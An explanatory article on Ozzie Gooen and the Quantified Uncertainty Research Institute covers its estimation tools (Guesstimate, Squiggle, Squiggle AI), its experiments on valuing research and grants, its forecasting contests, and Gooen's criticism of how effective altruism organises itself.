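# Ozzie Gooen and QURI: tools for estimation, forecasting and AI-assisted reasoning

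## Who is Ozzie Gooen, and what was QURI set up to do?

Ozzie Gooen is a programmer and researcher who builds software for estimating and forecasting. In 2019 he founded the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute (QURI), a small nonprofit, and ran it until June 2026, when he left to work on AI safety at Google DeepMind. His main tools are Guesstimate, a spreadsheet for uncertain numbers, and Squiggle, a programming language for the same purpose.

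He made most of this for people in effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to find and fund the most effective ways to do good. Its members have to choose between, say, malaria nets and pandemic research, when nobody can measure in advance what the research will achieve. Gooen usually calls his field epistemics, meaning the methods people or organisations use to form beliefs and judge how far to trust them.

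A few terms come up throughout his work. A probability distribution describes how likely each possible value of an uncertain quantity is. It lets an estimator write "probably between $30,000 and $90,000, with a small chance of far more" instead of the single figure a budget would show. In judgmental forecasting, people weigh evidence and state probabilities, which are later scored against what happened. Calibration is how closely those probabilities match how often the events occur. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives each of 100 events a 70% chance, about 70 of them happen.

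### From web developer to institute

In 2013, Gooen became a web developer at 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice to people who want to do good. He recalls hoping to do ambitious work there but finding that the effective altruism (EA) movement did not yet have the money for most ambitious software. He remembers that one of the main topics among effective altruists around 2014 was how to live cheaply. He co-founded .impact, a network of volunteers for EA projects, and announced its first "Workathon" in July 2015. He announced Guesstimate on 30 December that year. He also worked at startups, founded some of his own and consulted for large and small companies.

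In 2017 Gooen went to the Future of Humanity Institute, a research group at the University of Oxford, where he began the work that became QURI. He liked it there, but left largely because Oxford was a poor fit for programming projects, as he explained in the comments on *Downsides of Small Organizations in EA* (2023). In October 2019 he introduced Foretold, an open-source site for recording predictions, and QURI also began that year.

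QURI was set up to combine epistemics with software, mainly for researchers whose work might matter a great deal. Gooen wrote in *QURI is moving into maintenance mode* (2026), the post announcing his departure, that he had thought the area neglected and promising. He explained his reasoning at length in autumn 2021, arguing first that improving people's thinking deserves funding and then that software is a good way to do it.

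### Why fund wisdom and intelligence?

In October 2021, Gooen argued that effective altruists should fund research into the best ways to increase humanity's wisdom and intelligence. He listed interventions as different as rationality training, forecasting platforms, protections for journalists, online courses, antidepressants and brain-computer interfaces. All of them, he said, contribute to this same intermediate goal. A course that cures people of a bias and a forecasting system that informs their votes may both lead to better political decisions. A funder can therefore compare the two by how much they increase wisdom and intelligence, though this comparison leaves out their separate side benefits.

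He called that stock "wisdom and intelligence" and admitted that the definition was loose. He meant something like calibration, accuracy on the beliefs that matter, knowledge about important things, and the ability to do intellectual work efficiently.

Gooen listed the assumptions behind the argument. He assumed that the category was meaningful, and that researchers could compare the interventions in it without facing a problem dramatically harder than those EA had already taken on in global health and existential risk. He also assumed that little of this comparison had been done already, and that the interventions were promising enough to justify the effort.

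He offered precedents for the claim about difficulty. GiveWell, which ranks charities by cost-effectiveness, met similar scepticism at first, and the quality-adjusted life year, now a standard unit in health economics, took a long time to be accepted. On neglect, he observed that the movement was expanding its work on rationality, forecasting and institutional decision-making while mostly ignoring brain-computer interfaces and basic improvements to the internet. He also had a personal motive. When he tried to estimate the value of his own forecasting work, he found he first had to know what a gain in humanity's wisdom was worth, and it seemed silly for every forecasting project to answer that question alone.

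One commenter said the list was missing a premise, that the categories must differ a good deal in their potential for the research to be useful. The commenter doubted that they do, because individual projects probably vary far more than whole fields, and because the fields complement one another, so success in one will go with success in others. The commenter suggested funding across all the fields and judging each proposal on its merits.

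Gooen replied that he would fund several fields but expected some to be dramatically more exciting than others. He thought it fairly likely that 70% of the money belonged in just one. If the fields turned out about equal, he said, that would call for more research, since funders then shouldn't overlook any of them. That last argument is weak, because a funder choosing among roughly equal options loses little by dividing the money wrongly, and in that case the commenter's project-by-project method looks better. The case rests on his hunch that the fields differ a lot, which he described as a question for future researchers.

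Another commenter thought the essay overrated knowledge, because societies often know what the common good requires but fail to organise themselves to do it. Gooen thought such cases were highly unusual, and that most big coordination problems involve a lot of confusion, deception and stupidity.

A sympathetic reader worried that changing a culture is slow and "we don't have much time left", meaning before very powerful AI. Gooen agreed that advancing wisdom and intelligence probably would not be particularly useful if artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI able to match people across most intellectual work, were to arrive within five years. But he thought that even a chance somewhat under 30% that AGI was thirty or more years away was enough to justify the work. Less than five years later, he said that one of his reasons for leaving was that he now expected advanced AI sooner.

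### Why build software?

In November 2021 Gooen wrote *Ambitious Altruistic Software Engineering Efforts*, partly to help QURI decide whether to concentrate on engineering.

By Gooen's figure, the EA community had a net worth of over $40 billion. It also had plenty of mathematicians, engineers and entrepreneurs, yet its core organisations were philosophical in outlook and built little. He used finance as a model for how this could change. Early investors were clever people who bet on intuition with hardly any information, but the industry gradually specialised until data-heavy, quantitative methods became decisive in much of the market. Charitable grants and career choices are also bets, so altruists might expect to make a similar shift. He acknowledged that venture capital firms still invest on relatively little data, but they do rely on commercial databases of startups, and EA had nothing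 comparable.

Gooen wanted tools ranging from software that only EA organisations would use, to products for outsiders such as nuclear nonproliferation groups, to basic technologies like internet protocols. He put QURI's own open-source probability tools in the last group. A serious programme would cost from $10 million to more than $100 million a year.

Gooen argued that software projects are easier to budget and expand than research projects, because engineers are more alike than researchers. His example was Foretold. A contractor in Ukraine, whom he found through an agency and paid $30 an hour, wrote around 70% of its code for about $50,000. Funders can also measure the use of software more easily than the influence of a research paper, he said. A standing pool of engineers could switch to urgent work in an emergency, which he thought EA could have done more effectively when COVID-19 began.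 If EA would eventually want large software projects, smaller ones would teach it how to run them.

A commenter who often advised software engineers said that engineering rarely held such projects back, and that most items on Gooen's list first needed a lot of product work, meaning finding out who wants what and why. The commenter added that successful technology companies often have quite basic software, and that EA's hobby projects tend to fail because "they are not actually solving an important problem".

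Gooen suspected that the disagreement was about words. By "engineering efforts" he meant whole projects with all the skills they need, and he could not picture anyone hiring a group of product managers before the engineers. The people he hoped to fund were founder types who could do both jobs. But he agreed that the failures were mostly non-technical, at least early in a project. This weakens his case considerably, because predictable construction is worth less if the main risk lies in choosing what to build. Foretold, his example of cheap and predictable code, had not been operating for some time when he moved to close it in 2026.

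Another reader asked why EA should write its own tools when it could buy corporate licences for existing ones. Gooen almost entirely agreed and said he often recommended other people's software over Guesstimate. But he objected that a small team without a licence could not see or work with what others had made using the software.

### Criticism of EA's own institutions

Some of Gooen's writing is about how the movement is run. In an early exchange with the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), one of the movement's central organisations, he objected to a future of many tiny specialised groups. He wrote in the comments on *Things CEA Is Not Doing* that new nonprofits are hard to set up, that quality is hard to ensure across them, and that nobody can move talent quickly to an urgent programme. He wanted at least some general-purpose organisations of more than 40 people. Someone from CEA thanked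 him and said they had a different intuition about centralisation.

In December 2021 Gooen made a broader complaint. Ambitious projects, he wrote, often rest on a flimsy theory of why they are good for the world, and a group could easily spend $100 billion before it spends $100,000 on red-teaming that theory, or paying someone to attack it. Hardly anyone checks the moral plan, he argued, even though engineers check the technical one. He described a college professor, a rocket scientist, who kept turning down finance jobs at three times his salary because he believed that space settlements would protect humanity from extinction. When Gooen asked which dangers the settlements would protect against, the professor had barely thought about it. Gooen made the same criticism of SpaceX, Facebook and Andrew Carnegie's 3,000 libraries.

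Jason Crawford, who writes about the history of progress, worried that such scrutiny would kill the vision that makes great things happen. Gooen was willing to leave a team of three alone, but thought someone should run the check by the time a project has a thousand people. A commenter with an ambitious project of their own raised a harder objection. They said that most such projects fail to gain any traction, and that the effects of those that succeed are so tangled that one missing variable can reverse an estimate. This objection applies to QURI's own work as well as to billionaires' companies, because QURI made tools for producing this kind of estimate.

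When a reader asked whether someone might red-team EA, Gooen answered that this should be central to EA. He thought junior people rarely tried because it is hard to tell from outside whether a critic is careful or disgruntled. He suggested that especially daring people could start with the funders.

In November 2022 the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed, and EA lost the largest of its new funders. FTX's founder had become one of the movement's biggest donors, and Gooen estimates that EA's funding peaked that year. In February 2023 he published *Select Challenges with Criticism & Evaluation Around EA* and, two weeks later, a companion piece, *Who is Uncomfortable Critiquing Who, Around EA?*. In the second piece, which focuses on an imbalance of power, he wrote that powerful people have trouble answering critics in public but can still act against them behind the scenes, a combination he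 called "catastrophic for trust building". He also saw little public evaluation of organisations devoted to longtermism, the part of EA that gives great weight to the far future.

By June 2023 he had returned to the question of organisation size. EA's money came mostly from very few funders and went to many small organisations, and Gooen thought this unusual arrangement had the drawbacks of decentralisation without many of its benefits. A large organisation can lend staff to a new project within days, but in EA a person who wanted to try another team often had to resign and apply again, which could take two to six months or more. Part-time boards did the work of managers. Funders avoided telling a failing group to close and advised it to seek funding elsewhere, so it could linger for months as what he called a zombie. QURI had two people at the time. Gooen had spent months on tasks such as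 choosing accountants, and he described the work as isolating.

Gooen anticipated several objections. The most topical was that Effective Ventures, the charity that legally housed CEA, 80,000 Hours and other groups, was too big, because trouble from FTX had spread to all of them, including groups with no connection to the exchange. Gooen guessed that Effective Ventures had about 100 employees, against roughly 1,600 at the Gates Foundation, and concluded that size alone could not be the problem. The comparison shows that large charities can function, but it doesn't address the narrower worry about shared liability. He did allow that a few teams might need to be independent.

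His answer to people who think startups are more efficient was weaker. He wrote that all the companies from the startup incubator Y Combinator had together grown to be worth $600 billion since 2005, while Apple alone had grown from $30 billion to $2.7 trillion. Ben West replied in the comments that percentage growth is the better measure, and that Airbnb's value had grown about 46,000-fold since Y Combinator invested, compared with about 90-fold for Apple. West still agreed that startups are not "far more efficient".

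Joel Tan, who ran a small EA research group, added that founders work harder for something they own. Gooen thought this depended on the alternative. He would have been less motivated inside a mediocre organisation, but could imagine QURI doing well in a flexible one with resources to share. Peter Wildeford, an executive at the research organisation Rethink Priorities, attributed much of the problem to funders, saying that most like early bets and avoid the multi-year commitments that a large staff needs. Another reader feared that mergers would concentrate power. Gooen tentatively suggested having a much larger group regularly elect a small leadership.

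He proposed more mergers, more "labs" where teams could try out ideas before becoming independent, and more fiscal sponsorship, but not one central body. In fiscal sponsorship, an established charity gives a small project its legal and administrative home. QURI had just adopted this arrangement itself, with Rethink Priorities as its sponsor.

Gooen repeatedly raised the shortage of people whose job is to compare causes. He later wrote that he was a bit sad to learn that Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), EA's largest funder, no longer had a team to set priorities among global catastrophic risks. He had heard the change came in mid-2025 but knew of no public announcement.

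### Money, staff and the end of active work

QURI never became one of the larger organisations Gooen was asking for. Nuño Sempere worked full-time on research for a few years, and then Slava Matyuhin worked on Squiggle's engineering. In the last year, QURI was mainly Gooen. With contractors and collaborators, they built several applications, published more than 90 posts on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, and advised other EA organisations.

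QURI received money from Coefficient Giving, the Foresight Institute, two grantmaking funds close to the movement (the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Long-Term Future Fund), and some individual donors. Gooen gives no total, but he says that QURI mostly asked for much less than $1 million at a time, year by year, and that raising it was "definitely not trivial". FTX's Future Fund and, later, a forecasting programme at Coefficient Giving took a particular interest in this kind of work, but both closed fairly quickly. Gooen wrote that most EA money now goes to dedicated areas such as technical AI safety and biological risk. QURI's board included Ben Goldhaber, Jacob Lagerros, Andrew Critch and Abigail Olvera.

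People had often asked Gooen whether the tools could have earned enough to cover their costs. He answered that the market was small, and that reaching a bigger one would probably have meant turning the products into something else. He was unsure whether Squiggle offered large companies enough, especially as language models grew more powerful and changed what people need from decision tools. Selling to businesses would also have drawn him away from the altruistic researchers he wanted to help, whom he found more motivating than corporate contracts. He acknowledged that an easy path to a startup, with a co-founder to handle the business side, might have changed his mind.

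On 19 June 2026 he announced that QURI was going into maintenance mode, with no new software or research. He said he had felt particularly constrained by how much QURI could spend on computing power, and had grown more concerned that very capable AI could arrive soon. Google DeepMind had also offered him work on AI safety, which after long deliberation he judged to have a higher expected value than continuing at QURI. He was to start the following week and considered a full-time return to QURI unlikely.

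Guesstimate, Squiggle Hub (a website where people write and share Squiggle models) and RoastMyPost (which uses language models to review writing) will stay online. QURI will pay for hosting, apply security updates and look at outside contributions when it can. It is formally closing Foretold and Metaforecast (a search tool for forecasts from many sites), which had not worked for some time. Gooen remains president of the board. QURI has a couple of part-time contractors and no full-time staff, and it has committed funding for at least four years of basic upkeep.

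When a reader offered to take over QURI, Gooen advised against it for anyone who did not specifically want Guesstimate or Squiggle. He said QURI had a simple brand and a niche community that knew its history, but no staff and little intellectual property, so a new organisation might work just as well. He also released his unpublished drafts and notes, most of them old and some from as early as 2017, after using the AI model Claude to organise and summarise them.

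## How do his tools turn guesses into estimates, and can the results be trusted?

Gooen built his tools for Fermi estimates, rough answers people get by breaking a hard quantity into parts that are easier to guess. For instance, someone can estimate a project's cost by multiplying the hours it will take by the hourly rate. Most people use a single number for each part, which makes the answer look more certain than it is. Guesstimate and Squiggle let them enter a range for each part and get a range for the answer.

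### Guesstimate and Monte Carlo simulation

Suppose a job will take 100 to 1,000 hours, at $20 to $80 an hour. Both ranges are 90% intervals, meaning that the estimator sees a 5% chance of a value below the range and a 5% chance of one above it. The 90% interval for the total cost is narrower than the $2,000 to $80,000 you get by multiplying the two low ends and the two high ends, because a job rarely has both unusually short hours and an unusually low hourly rate. FlowingData's *an uncertain spreadsheet for estimates* (2016), a notice of Guesstimate's launch, warned against multiplying the ends this way.

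Guesstimate uses Monte Carlo simulation instead. It draws a random number of hours from the first range and a random rate from the second, multiplies them to get a cost, and repeats this about 5,000 times. The middle 90% of those costs, here about $3,300 to $48,500, is the new interval. The median is near $12,600 and the mean near $17,700. The $2,000 to $80,000 range covers almost 98% of the simulated costs.

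These figures assume that both ranges are lognormal distributions, which never go below zero and have a long tail of high values. Guesstimate's *Input Types* recommends lognormals for such quantities, and the software treats the two numbers entered as the 5th and 95th percentiles. The mean is so far above the median because a few very expensive outcomes in the tail pull it up. Effective altruists usually care about the mean because they compare projects by expected value.

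The figures also assume that hours and rates are unrelated, a judgement that neither range shows. If long jobs tended to need expensive people, the interval would be wider. If hours and rates were perfectly correlated, multiplying the endpoints would give the correct interval.

People could already run such simulations with Excel plug-ins and statistical packages, but Gooen (2015), in *Guesstimate*, complained that these were expensive or hard to learn, and bad for sharing. He had quit his job four months earlier to build a free, browser-based version. He told the Online Journalism Blog (*A new data journalism tool*, 2016) that engineering had inspired him. He thought people could not optimise business, political and personal decisions as engineers do because the uncertainty was far greater, so he wanted to make uncertainty easier to work with.

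One of his first models reproduced an estimate by 80,000 Hours of how much influence a British politician has. A reader thought the final interval looked much too narrow and noticed that some of the inputs were single numbers with no range. Gooen agreed that it was narrow, and suggested that the original model might have understated its uncertainty, in which case Guesstimate had already revealed something that was not obvious in the article. That's a fair reply, but it only helps readers who open the model and look at the inputs. The basic false-precision objection to Gooen's tools is that an interval looks like an honest admission of doubt even when its author was overconfident. When another reader asked whether Guesstimate could help overconfident users improve their calibration, he said that was the plan, after a lot of other statistical work.

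According to Guesstimate's documentation, people use it mostly for cost estimates and forecasts in small companies, and the most popular model estimates how long it takes to get ready for preschool.

### What Squiggle adds

QURI released Squiggle in early access in August 2022. The language starts from Guesstimate's notation, and the cost example takes three lines:

```
hours = 100 to 1000
rate = 20 to 80
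cost = hours * rate
```

Squiggle's function reference defines "to" as a lognormal distribution with a 90% interval between the two numbers. In the last line, `cost` is a whole distribution, and later lines can add to it, multiply it or pass it to a function. An estimator can therefore write a calculation once, say for the cost of saving a life, and reuse it for twenty countries. Squiggle also needs less simulation than Guesstimate did at its launch, because it can calculate some results exactly with a formula. For example, the product of two lognormals is also lognormal.

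Squiggle has a deliberately narrow purpose. *Squiggle Early Access* (2022) warned that it was not a tool for substantial data analysis and did not support Bayesian inference, the standard method of revising probabilities in the light of data. *What is estimational programming*, an explanation by a QURI contractor, says that Squiggle is for writing down beliefs, whereas languages such as Stan are for updating them. Squiggle cannot check whether the ranges an estimator enters, such as 100 to 1,000 hours, are reasonable.

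Squiggle Hub, the free site for sharing these models, followed in August 2023. *Announcing Squiggle Hub* (2023) compared it to a more powerful but less visual Guesstimate. Sharing matters because other people can find a model's bad assumptions only if they can see them.

### Relative value functions

Comparing many different projects requires a common unit, such as years of healthy life or percentage points of extinction risk. In May 2023 Gooen argued that using these units loses important information.

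Suppose project A is worth 2X and project B is worth X, where X is very uncertain and runs from 1 to 1,000. A is then exactly twice as good as B, whatever X turns out to be. An analyst lists A as "2 to 2,000" and B as "1 to 1,000". If somebody else later divides A by B, treating them as unrelated, they get a 90% interval of about 0.015 to 264 and wrongly conclude that B has a 41% chance of being the better project.

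Squiggle uses what it calls sample sets to avoid this error. It draws one list of possible values for X and calculates both A and B from that list. The ratio of A to B is then always 2, whether X is 40 (A is 80 and B is 40) or 700 (A is 1,400 and B is 700).

In Gooen's example, if $1 is worth anywhere from 0.001 to 100 minutes of healthy life, then $5 is worth 0.005 to 500 minutes. The ratio between the two should be 5, but dividing them as if they were unrelated gives a ratio between 0.0015 and 17,000.

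His remedy was the relative value function, a small program that takes the names of two items and returns a probability distribution for the ratio of their values. He demonstrated it with $1, $5, a 0.001% chance of death and a 0.005% chance of death. Four lines of estimates produce all sixteen comparisons. The exchange rate between money and risk of death is very uncertain, at $10 to $10,000 for the smaller risk, but the ranges for comparing the two sums of money or the two risks stay narrow. This is useful because most real choices are between similar things. Two people who disagree about whether climate work is better than nuclear work may still agree about which climate project is better.

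One commenter objected that the table of ratios only displayed a utility function, a rule that gives each outcome a value. They said the hard part was estimating how the values vary together, and that Gooen's example was easy because the relationships in it were simple. Gooen agreed that the table displayed a utility function, but he wanted a practical way to store one so that several people could contribute without first agreeing on a scale. Another commenter said that statisticians had solved the estimation problem in 1952, using regression on paired comparisons. The first commenter replied that this method gives an average for each item but not the correlations, which were the hard part.

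Gooen acknowledged that the functions need new software and specialised labour, and that the audience has to learn to read them. A single ratio also works badly when an item might be worth nothing or do harm, so those cases need a more complicated format.

I think the commenter's worry about estimation is the serious one, because the method is exact only when somebody knows how two items are related. The relationship between $1 and $5 is obvious, but somebody has to guess the ratio between two research grants, and QURI had already tried asking people to do that.

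### How well do experts agree on what research is worth?

Nuño Sempere designed, ran and wrote up two experiments on this in 2022. Gooen was one of the estimators in both and commented on the drafts.

In *Valuing research works by eliciting comparisons from EA researchers*, Sempere (2022) asked six researchers to compare 15 documents, ranging from an EA Forum comment to Claude Shannon's founding paper on information theory. The researchers used an app that showed them two documents at a time, and estimated how many times as valuable the first was as the second. Each spent one to two hours on the task.

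The researchers ranked the documents in fairly similar orders but differed greatly on how much more valuable one was than another. Fin Moorhouse's highest value was roughly 126,000 times the lowest (5.1 orders of magnitude), while Gavin Leech's was about four trillion times the lowest (12.6 orders). The researchers also contradicted themselves. Misha Yagudin's step-by-step answers implied that one document was 400 times as valuable as another, but Yagudin's direct comparison put the ratio at 33. Leech tried particularly hard to be consistent, yet one ratio was 10 when calculated one way and 50,000 when calculated another.

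Sempere had hoped to turn the group's average into a unit of research value, so that forecasters could predict how the group would rate new projects. After seeing the results, he wanted to find better ways of asking for ratings first, and wrote that the exercise could be read as "garbage in, garbage out". Participants had spent only an hour or two, and he expected that more time would have helped. But he also guessed that grantmakers are just as inconsistent, and estimated that this group would influence several million dollars of funding.

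Sempere (2022), in *An experiment eliciting relative estimates for Open Philanthropy’s 2018 AI safety grants*, tried a longer procedure on nine grants. Five of the six participants valued each grant twice, once with the comparison app, which now accepted ranges, and once by filling in a tree that linked the grant to a reference grant and finally to a year of work by Paul Christiano, a well-known AI safety researcher. This produced 45 pairs of 90% intervals, one pair per person per grant. In 19 pairs, the two intervals did not overlap. One researcher's intervals did not overlap for six of the nine grants, while another's did not overlap for only one.

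About a month later the group discussed the grants for an hour and estimated again, and this time the answers mostly agreed. For the first grant, to Oxford for research on the global politics of AI, all six intervals overlapped, but wide intervals overlap easily, and one of these ran from 0.1 to 1,000 and another from -16 to 54. Sempere called the convergence a positive but weak sign of accuracy, because group-think could also have caused it. He suggested having a separate group value the same grants independently. He also thought most of the ranges were too narrow, perhaps because he had not made clear whether people should estimate actual values or averages.

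Sempere came to think that quick comparisons might suit minor decisions, but that important ones deserved an explicit model of how a grant has its effect. He illustrated this with the Oxford group GovAI. He assumed a 12% chance that somebody builds AGI before 2030, a 30% chance that this happens in Britain, and a 90% chance that the builder is then DeepMind. He also assumed that GovAI raises the odds of a good outcome from 50% to 55%. From these numbers, he reported that GovAI reduces existential risk by 0.081%, and that using ranges instead of single numbers raised this to 0.52%.

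Both results are wrong. His numbers multiply to 0.162%, and the ranges he gave have a mean of about 0.05%, so adding the uncertainty lowers the estimate, but he reported a sixfold rise. His conclusion that GovAI was an outstanding opportunity still holds, because he was comparing it with a price of $100 million to $1 billion for every 0.01% of risk. Sempere liked this kind of model because its parts are easy to scrutinise, and the first error is indeed easy to find with a calculator, but a reader who only wanted the headline figure would not check.

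### The 2022 Squiggle challenge

In August 2022, QURI's *$1,000 Squiggle Experimentation Challenge* offered $600, $300 and $100 for the best uses of the new language. Sempere (2023) reports in *Winners of the Squiggle Experimentation and 80,000 Hours Quantification Challenges* that the announcement got 1,139 views on the EA Forum and three people entered. Gooen, Sempere and Quinn Dougherty judged the entries by estimating their relative value.

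They gave 67% of the total value to a model that added ranges to GiveWell's calculation of the lives saved by malaria nets in the Democratic Republic of Congo. A model of a campaign against lead poisoning in Malawi got 26%. Part of the Malawi model would not run at first. In response to its author's feedback, QURI sped up Squiggle until the whole model ran in 3 to 7 seconds.

The last 7% went to Erich Grunewald's estimate of how many billionaires EA would have in five years. His model gave a 5% to 10% chance that the number would fall. The judges decided before October, and FTX collapsed in November. Sempere thought people might have made better career and spending decisions if they had used the estimate, but he had the impression that everyone forgot about it. One unlikely event coming true is little evidence of the model's accuracy, but the model did include a possibility that a single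 best guess would have left out.

A companion contest offered $5,000 for estimates of the value of the careers that 80,000 Hours recommends. It drew five entries, which the judges found ingenious but far from complete. One entrant used an economic model to conclude "with 99.7% confidence" that the next person would do more good by expanding EA than by working directly on existential risk. Sempere pointed out that this figure assumed the model was right, and that if the conclusion was false, the most likely reason was that the model was wrong.

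A simulation carries the uncertainty in the inputs through to the answer, but it takes the formula as given. If the estimator leaves out an important factor, the interval does not get any wider. This limitation applies to everything QURI built.

### Squiggle AI

By 2025 Gooen had concluded that the programming was an obstacle. Gooen (2025) wrote in *Introducing Squiggle AI* that even highly skilled experts struggled with the basics and often made errors in their models. Squiggle AI let people describe in ordinary English what they wanted to estimate, and a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, wrote the Squiggle code.

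Claude had little information about Squiggle, so the software gave it about 20,000 tokens (word fragments) of documentation and took it through a fixed series of steps. Claude wrote a first draft, the software ran it, and if the code failed, Claude tried to fix it until it ran. Claude then checked the results, changed anything that seemed suspicious, and improved the explanations. The user could repeat or skip these last steps. A typical run cost 10 to 35 cents, took up to three minutes and produced 100 to 200 lines of code.

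In one model, giving $1 billion to the Against Malaria Foundation would produce an estimated 8 million years of healthy life, compared with 9,000 from spending it on restoring Notre-Dame. Another model valued the social benefits of smoking for a teenager at $500 to $2,000 a year, a range Gooen called clearly overconfident.

He found the tool useful. Making a model had taken him two to three hours, and with the tool it took 10 to 30 minutes. But he told users not to trust the default ranges or the key assumptions. The models were often highly overconfident and left out important considerations, and separate runs on the same question often gave very different results. He recommended generating two to four versions and then editing heavily. QURI had no quantitative measure of the models' quality, partly because nobody knows the true cost-effectiveness of most things.

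The repair loop fixes code that crashes, which is the easiest kind of error to detect, but it may well miss bad assumptions in code that runs. Stronger models have long since replaced Claude 3.5 Sonnet and would probably make fewer mistakes of both kinds, but QURI published no comparison showing how many fewer.

### The Fermi Model Competition

A month later, QURI's *$300 Fermi Model Competition* (2025) invited people to find creative ways to use AI for estimates. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored each entry three times, and QURI averaged the results. Surprise made up 40% of the score, while robustness, overall quality, and relevance to EA and rationalist readers made up 20% each. QURI reserved the right to penalise entries that seemed designed to please the AI judge, but it found none.

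Seven people submitted eight entries. QURI first announced that a user called kairos_ had won. QURI had published the workings of its scoring app, which it had written quickly with AI, and a participant who then examined them found an error in the calculations. The comments on *$300 Fermi Model Competition* record that the prize went to dmartin89 instead, and that Gooen paid for a $100 second prize himself.

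The final scores in *Evaluation Results* were 7.8 out of 10 for dmartin89 and 7.6 for kairos_. The winning model estimated that climate migrants would produce nearly 300,000 extra patents over 30 years, worth about $148 billion, or $4,582 per migrant. The per-migrant figure is falsely precise. Claude noted that the result depended heavily on an assumption that 15% of migrants would move to centres of innovation, but still gave the model the highest robustness score in the contest.

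The emphasis on surprise also affected the ranking. An entry by niplav matched kairos_'s on robustness and quality but finished seventh, mostly because Claude gave it 3.3 for surprise, compared with 7.0 for kairos_'s. A surprising model is more interesting than one that only confirms what everyone believed, but wrong models are often surprising too. Nobody checked the entries against an independent answer, so the ranking reflects Claude's judgments and doesn't measure accuracy.

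### Is it worth the effort?

Sempere's grant experiment took 20 to 40 hours of work, or about 2.6 to 4.9 hours per grant. He calculated that valuing all of EA's grants this way, perhaps 300 to 1,000 a year, would need the equivalent of half to two full-time staff, less than he had expected. That seems cheap for a movement that gives away so much money, if the estimates are good enough to improve its decisions, but his own results leave doubt about whether they are.

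Few people took up the newer tools. In the months before Squiggle AI's launch post, 30 people outside QURI ran it 168 times. About 20 had attended workshops, where they strongly preferred it to writing code by hand. Gooen called this modest but promising, and said it was unclear how much use to expect without significant promotion.

Roman Leventov, a commenter on the launch post, questioned whether QURI needed its own language. Leventov believed Python notebooks using PyMC, an established statistics library, could be just as interactive, and suspected they could handle bigger models. Gooen replied that QURI had seen several fashionable technologies fade, and that Squiggle was easy for his team to adapt to this kind of estimation. He added that most of the work behind Squiggle AI did not depend on the Squiggle language, so the tool could produce Python later if users wanted it.

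This reply is a stronger defense of Squiggle AI than of Squiggle. If a language model can write a good simulation in any programming language, fewer people need a language designed to be easy for humans to write. Gooen partly conceded this in the comments on *QURI is moving into maintenance mode*, saying he was unsure whether Squiggle was still a strong enough basis for a large company. He maintained that impactful researchers still use both Squiggle and Guesstimate, but did not say how many.

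## Can forecasting be extended to the questions that decision-makers care about?

Nobody can score most estimates of what a charity or research project is worth, because nobody ever learns the true value. Forecasts of elections and economic figures can be scored, but funders usually have vaguer questions, such as whether a grant was a good idea. In November 2018 Gooen proposed a way to score forecasts on vague questions too, which he called prediction-augmented evaluation. Forecasters would predict what a trusted evaluator would conclude, and the evaluator would check only some of the cases.

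### Predicting the evaluator

His example was a reviewer named Samantha, who rates research papers from 1 to 10. Many people trust her reviews, but she has time for only a few papers. So other people predict her rating of each of 100 papers as a probability distribution. After a month the organisers draw 10 papers at random, Samantha reviews them, and the forecasters earn money based on how well they predicted those 10 ratings. Because they don't know which papers will be drawn, they have a reason to forecast all of them carefully. After a few rounds, everyone can see how accurate the forecasts are and decide how much to rely on them for the papers Samantha never reads.

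Suppose a full review takes 20 hours. Samantha would need 2,000 hours to review all 100 papers. If she reviews 10, and three forecasters spend an hour each on every paper, she spends 200 hours and they spend 300, for a total of 500. She could also use some of the time saved to review more carefully. Gooen imagined a reviewer who normally spends 4 hours on a paper but would spend 40 on each one selected for review.

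The scheme doesn't save money on forecasters' pay. If a forecaster wants $20 for an hour's work on a paper and only one paper in ten counts, the average payment for a paper that counts must be $200. If the organisers add papers without adding reviews, they have to raise that payment further.

The forecasts are useful only if people trust the evaluator and the evaluator is consistent enough to predict. Forecasting a case must also take much less work than evaluating it. The unchecked cases must resemble the checked ones, so the basic version picks the cases to check at random. Gooen considered letting the evaluator challenge the most doubtful forecasts instead. This might use her time better, but forecasters would then concentrate on the cases they expected her to pick. Even if all these conditions are met, accurate forecasts will reproduce the evaluator's mistakes. If Samantha overrates long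 papers, an accurate forecaster will predict high ratings for them.

Gooen was most excited about estimating the expected value of projects this way. He thought he might have to keep some results private, because important public estimates would easily anger people. He also suggested using the method for website moderation, with new moderators predicting what trusted ones would decide.

### Foretold and the 2019 experiment

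The scheme needed software that could record many probability distributions. *Introducing Foretold.io* (2019) presented Gooen's site for this, which QURI has since closed. Foretold accepted distributions of any shape, while most forecasting tools at the time accepted only yes-or-no questions or fairly simple distributions. It also let groups forecast in private. Gooen had talked to several EA organisations that made internal forecasts, and almost all used Google Docs.

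Gooen compared Foretold with Metaculus, a large public forecasting site. He thought Metaculus was better at directing many people to one list of questions. Foretold was for trying out new methods. It also showed everyone's predictions to anyone with access to the question, while Metaculus hid them.

Later that year Gooen and several collaborators used Foretold to test prediction-augmented evaluation, and described the results in *Amplifying generalist research via forecasting* (2019). Their evaluator was Elizabeth Van Nostrand, an independent researcher known for checking the claims in popular books. She chose 10 claims from *The Unbound Prometheus*, a history of the industrial revolution. One was that Britain's legal climate favoured industry more than continental Europe's did. She spent three minutes on each claim and recorded a first guess at how likely it was to be true.

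Nineteen forecasters, mostly from EA and nearby communities, then predicted what Van Nostrand would conclude after researching each claim for about 45 minutes. They received a base payment, plus more if they did better than the group's average. The organisers randomly chose 8 of the 10 claims, and Van Nostrand spent six hours on them. She could use the forecasters' sources and arguments from the start, but saw their predictions only after reaching her own conclusions. She could then revise her conclusions, but did not change any of them.

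The organisers measured accuracy with a log score, the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what happened. A perfect score is 0, and confident mistakes score far below that. The group's average forecast scored about -0.5, roughly the score for giving 70% to an event that then happened. Van Nostrand's three-minute guesses scored about -4, roughly the score for giving such an event 5%. A second group, made up of paid online workers, also scored about -4.

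The organisers measured value for money by comparing how much the forecasters and Van Nostrand's research each reduced uncertainty per dollar. The forecasters achieved 72% or 73% of the reduction per dollar that her research did. Forecasting a claim cost 20% more than having her research it, which implies that the forecasters reduced uncertainty about 87% as much as she did. The costs excluded the organisers' own time.

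The experiment showed that people could predict a careful researcher's conclusions, but it was a poor test of how much time this could save. The organisers estimated that a forecaster spent about 30 minutes on each claim, while Van Nostrand needed only 45, so there was little time to save. She also checked eight claims out of ten, so the experiment could not show whether forecasters would still work hard if she checked only one in a hundred.

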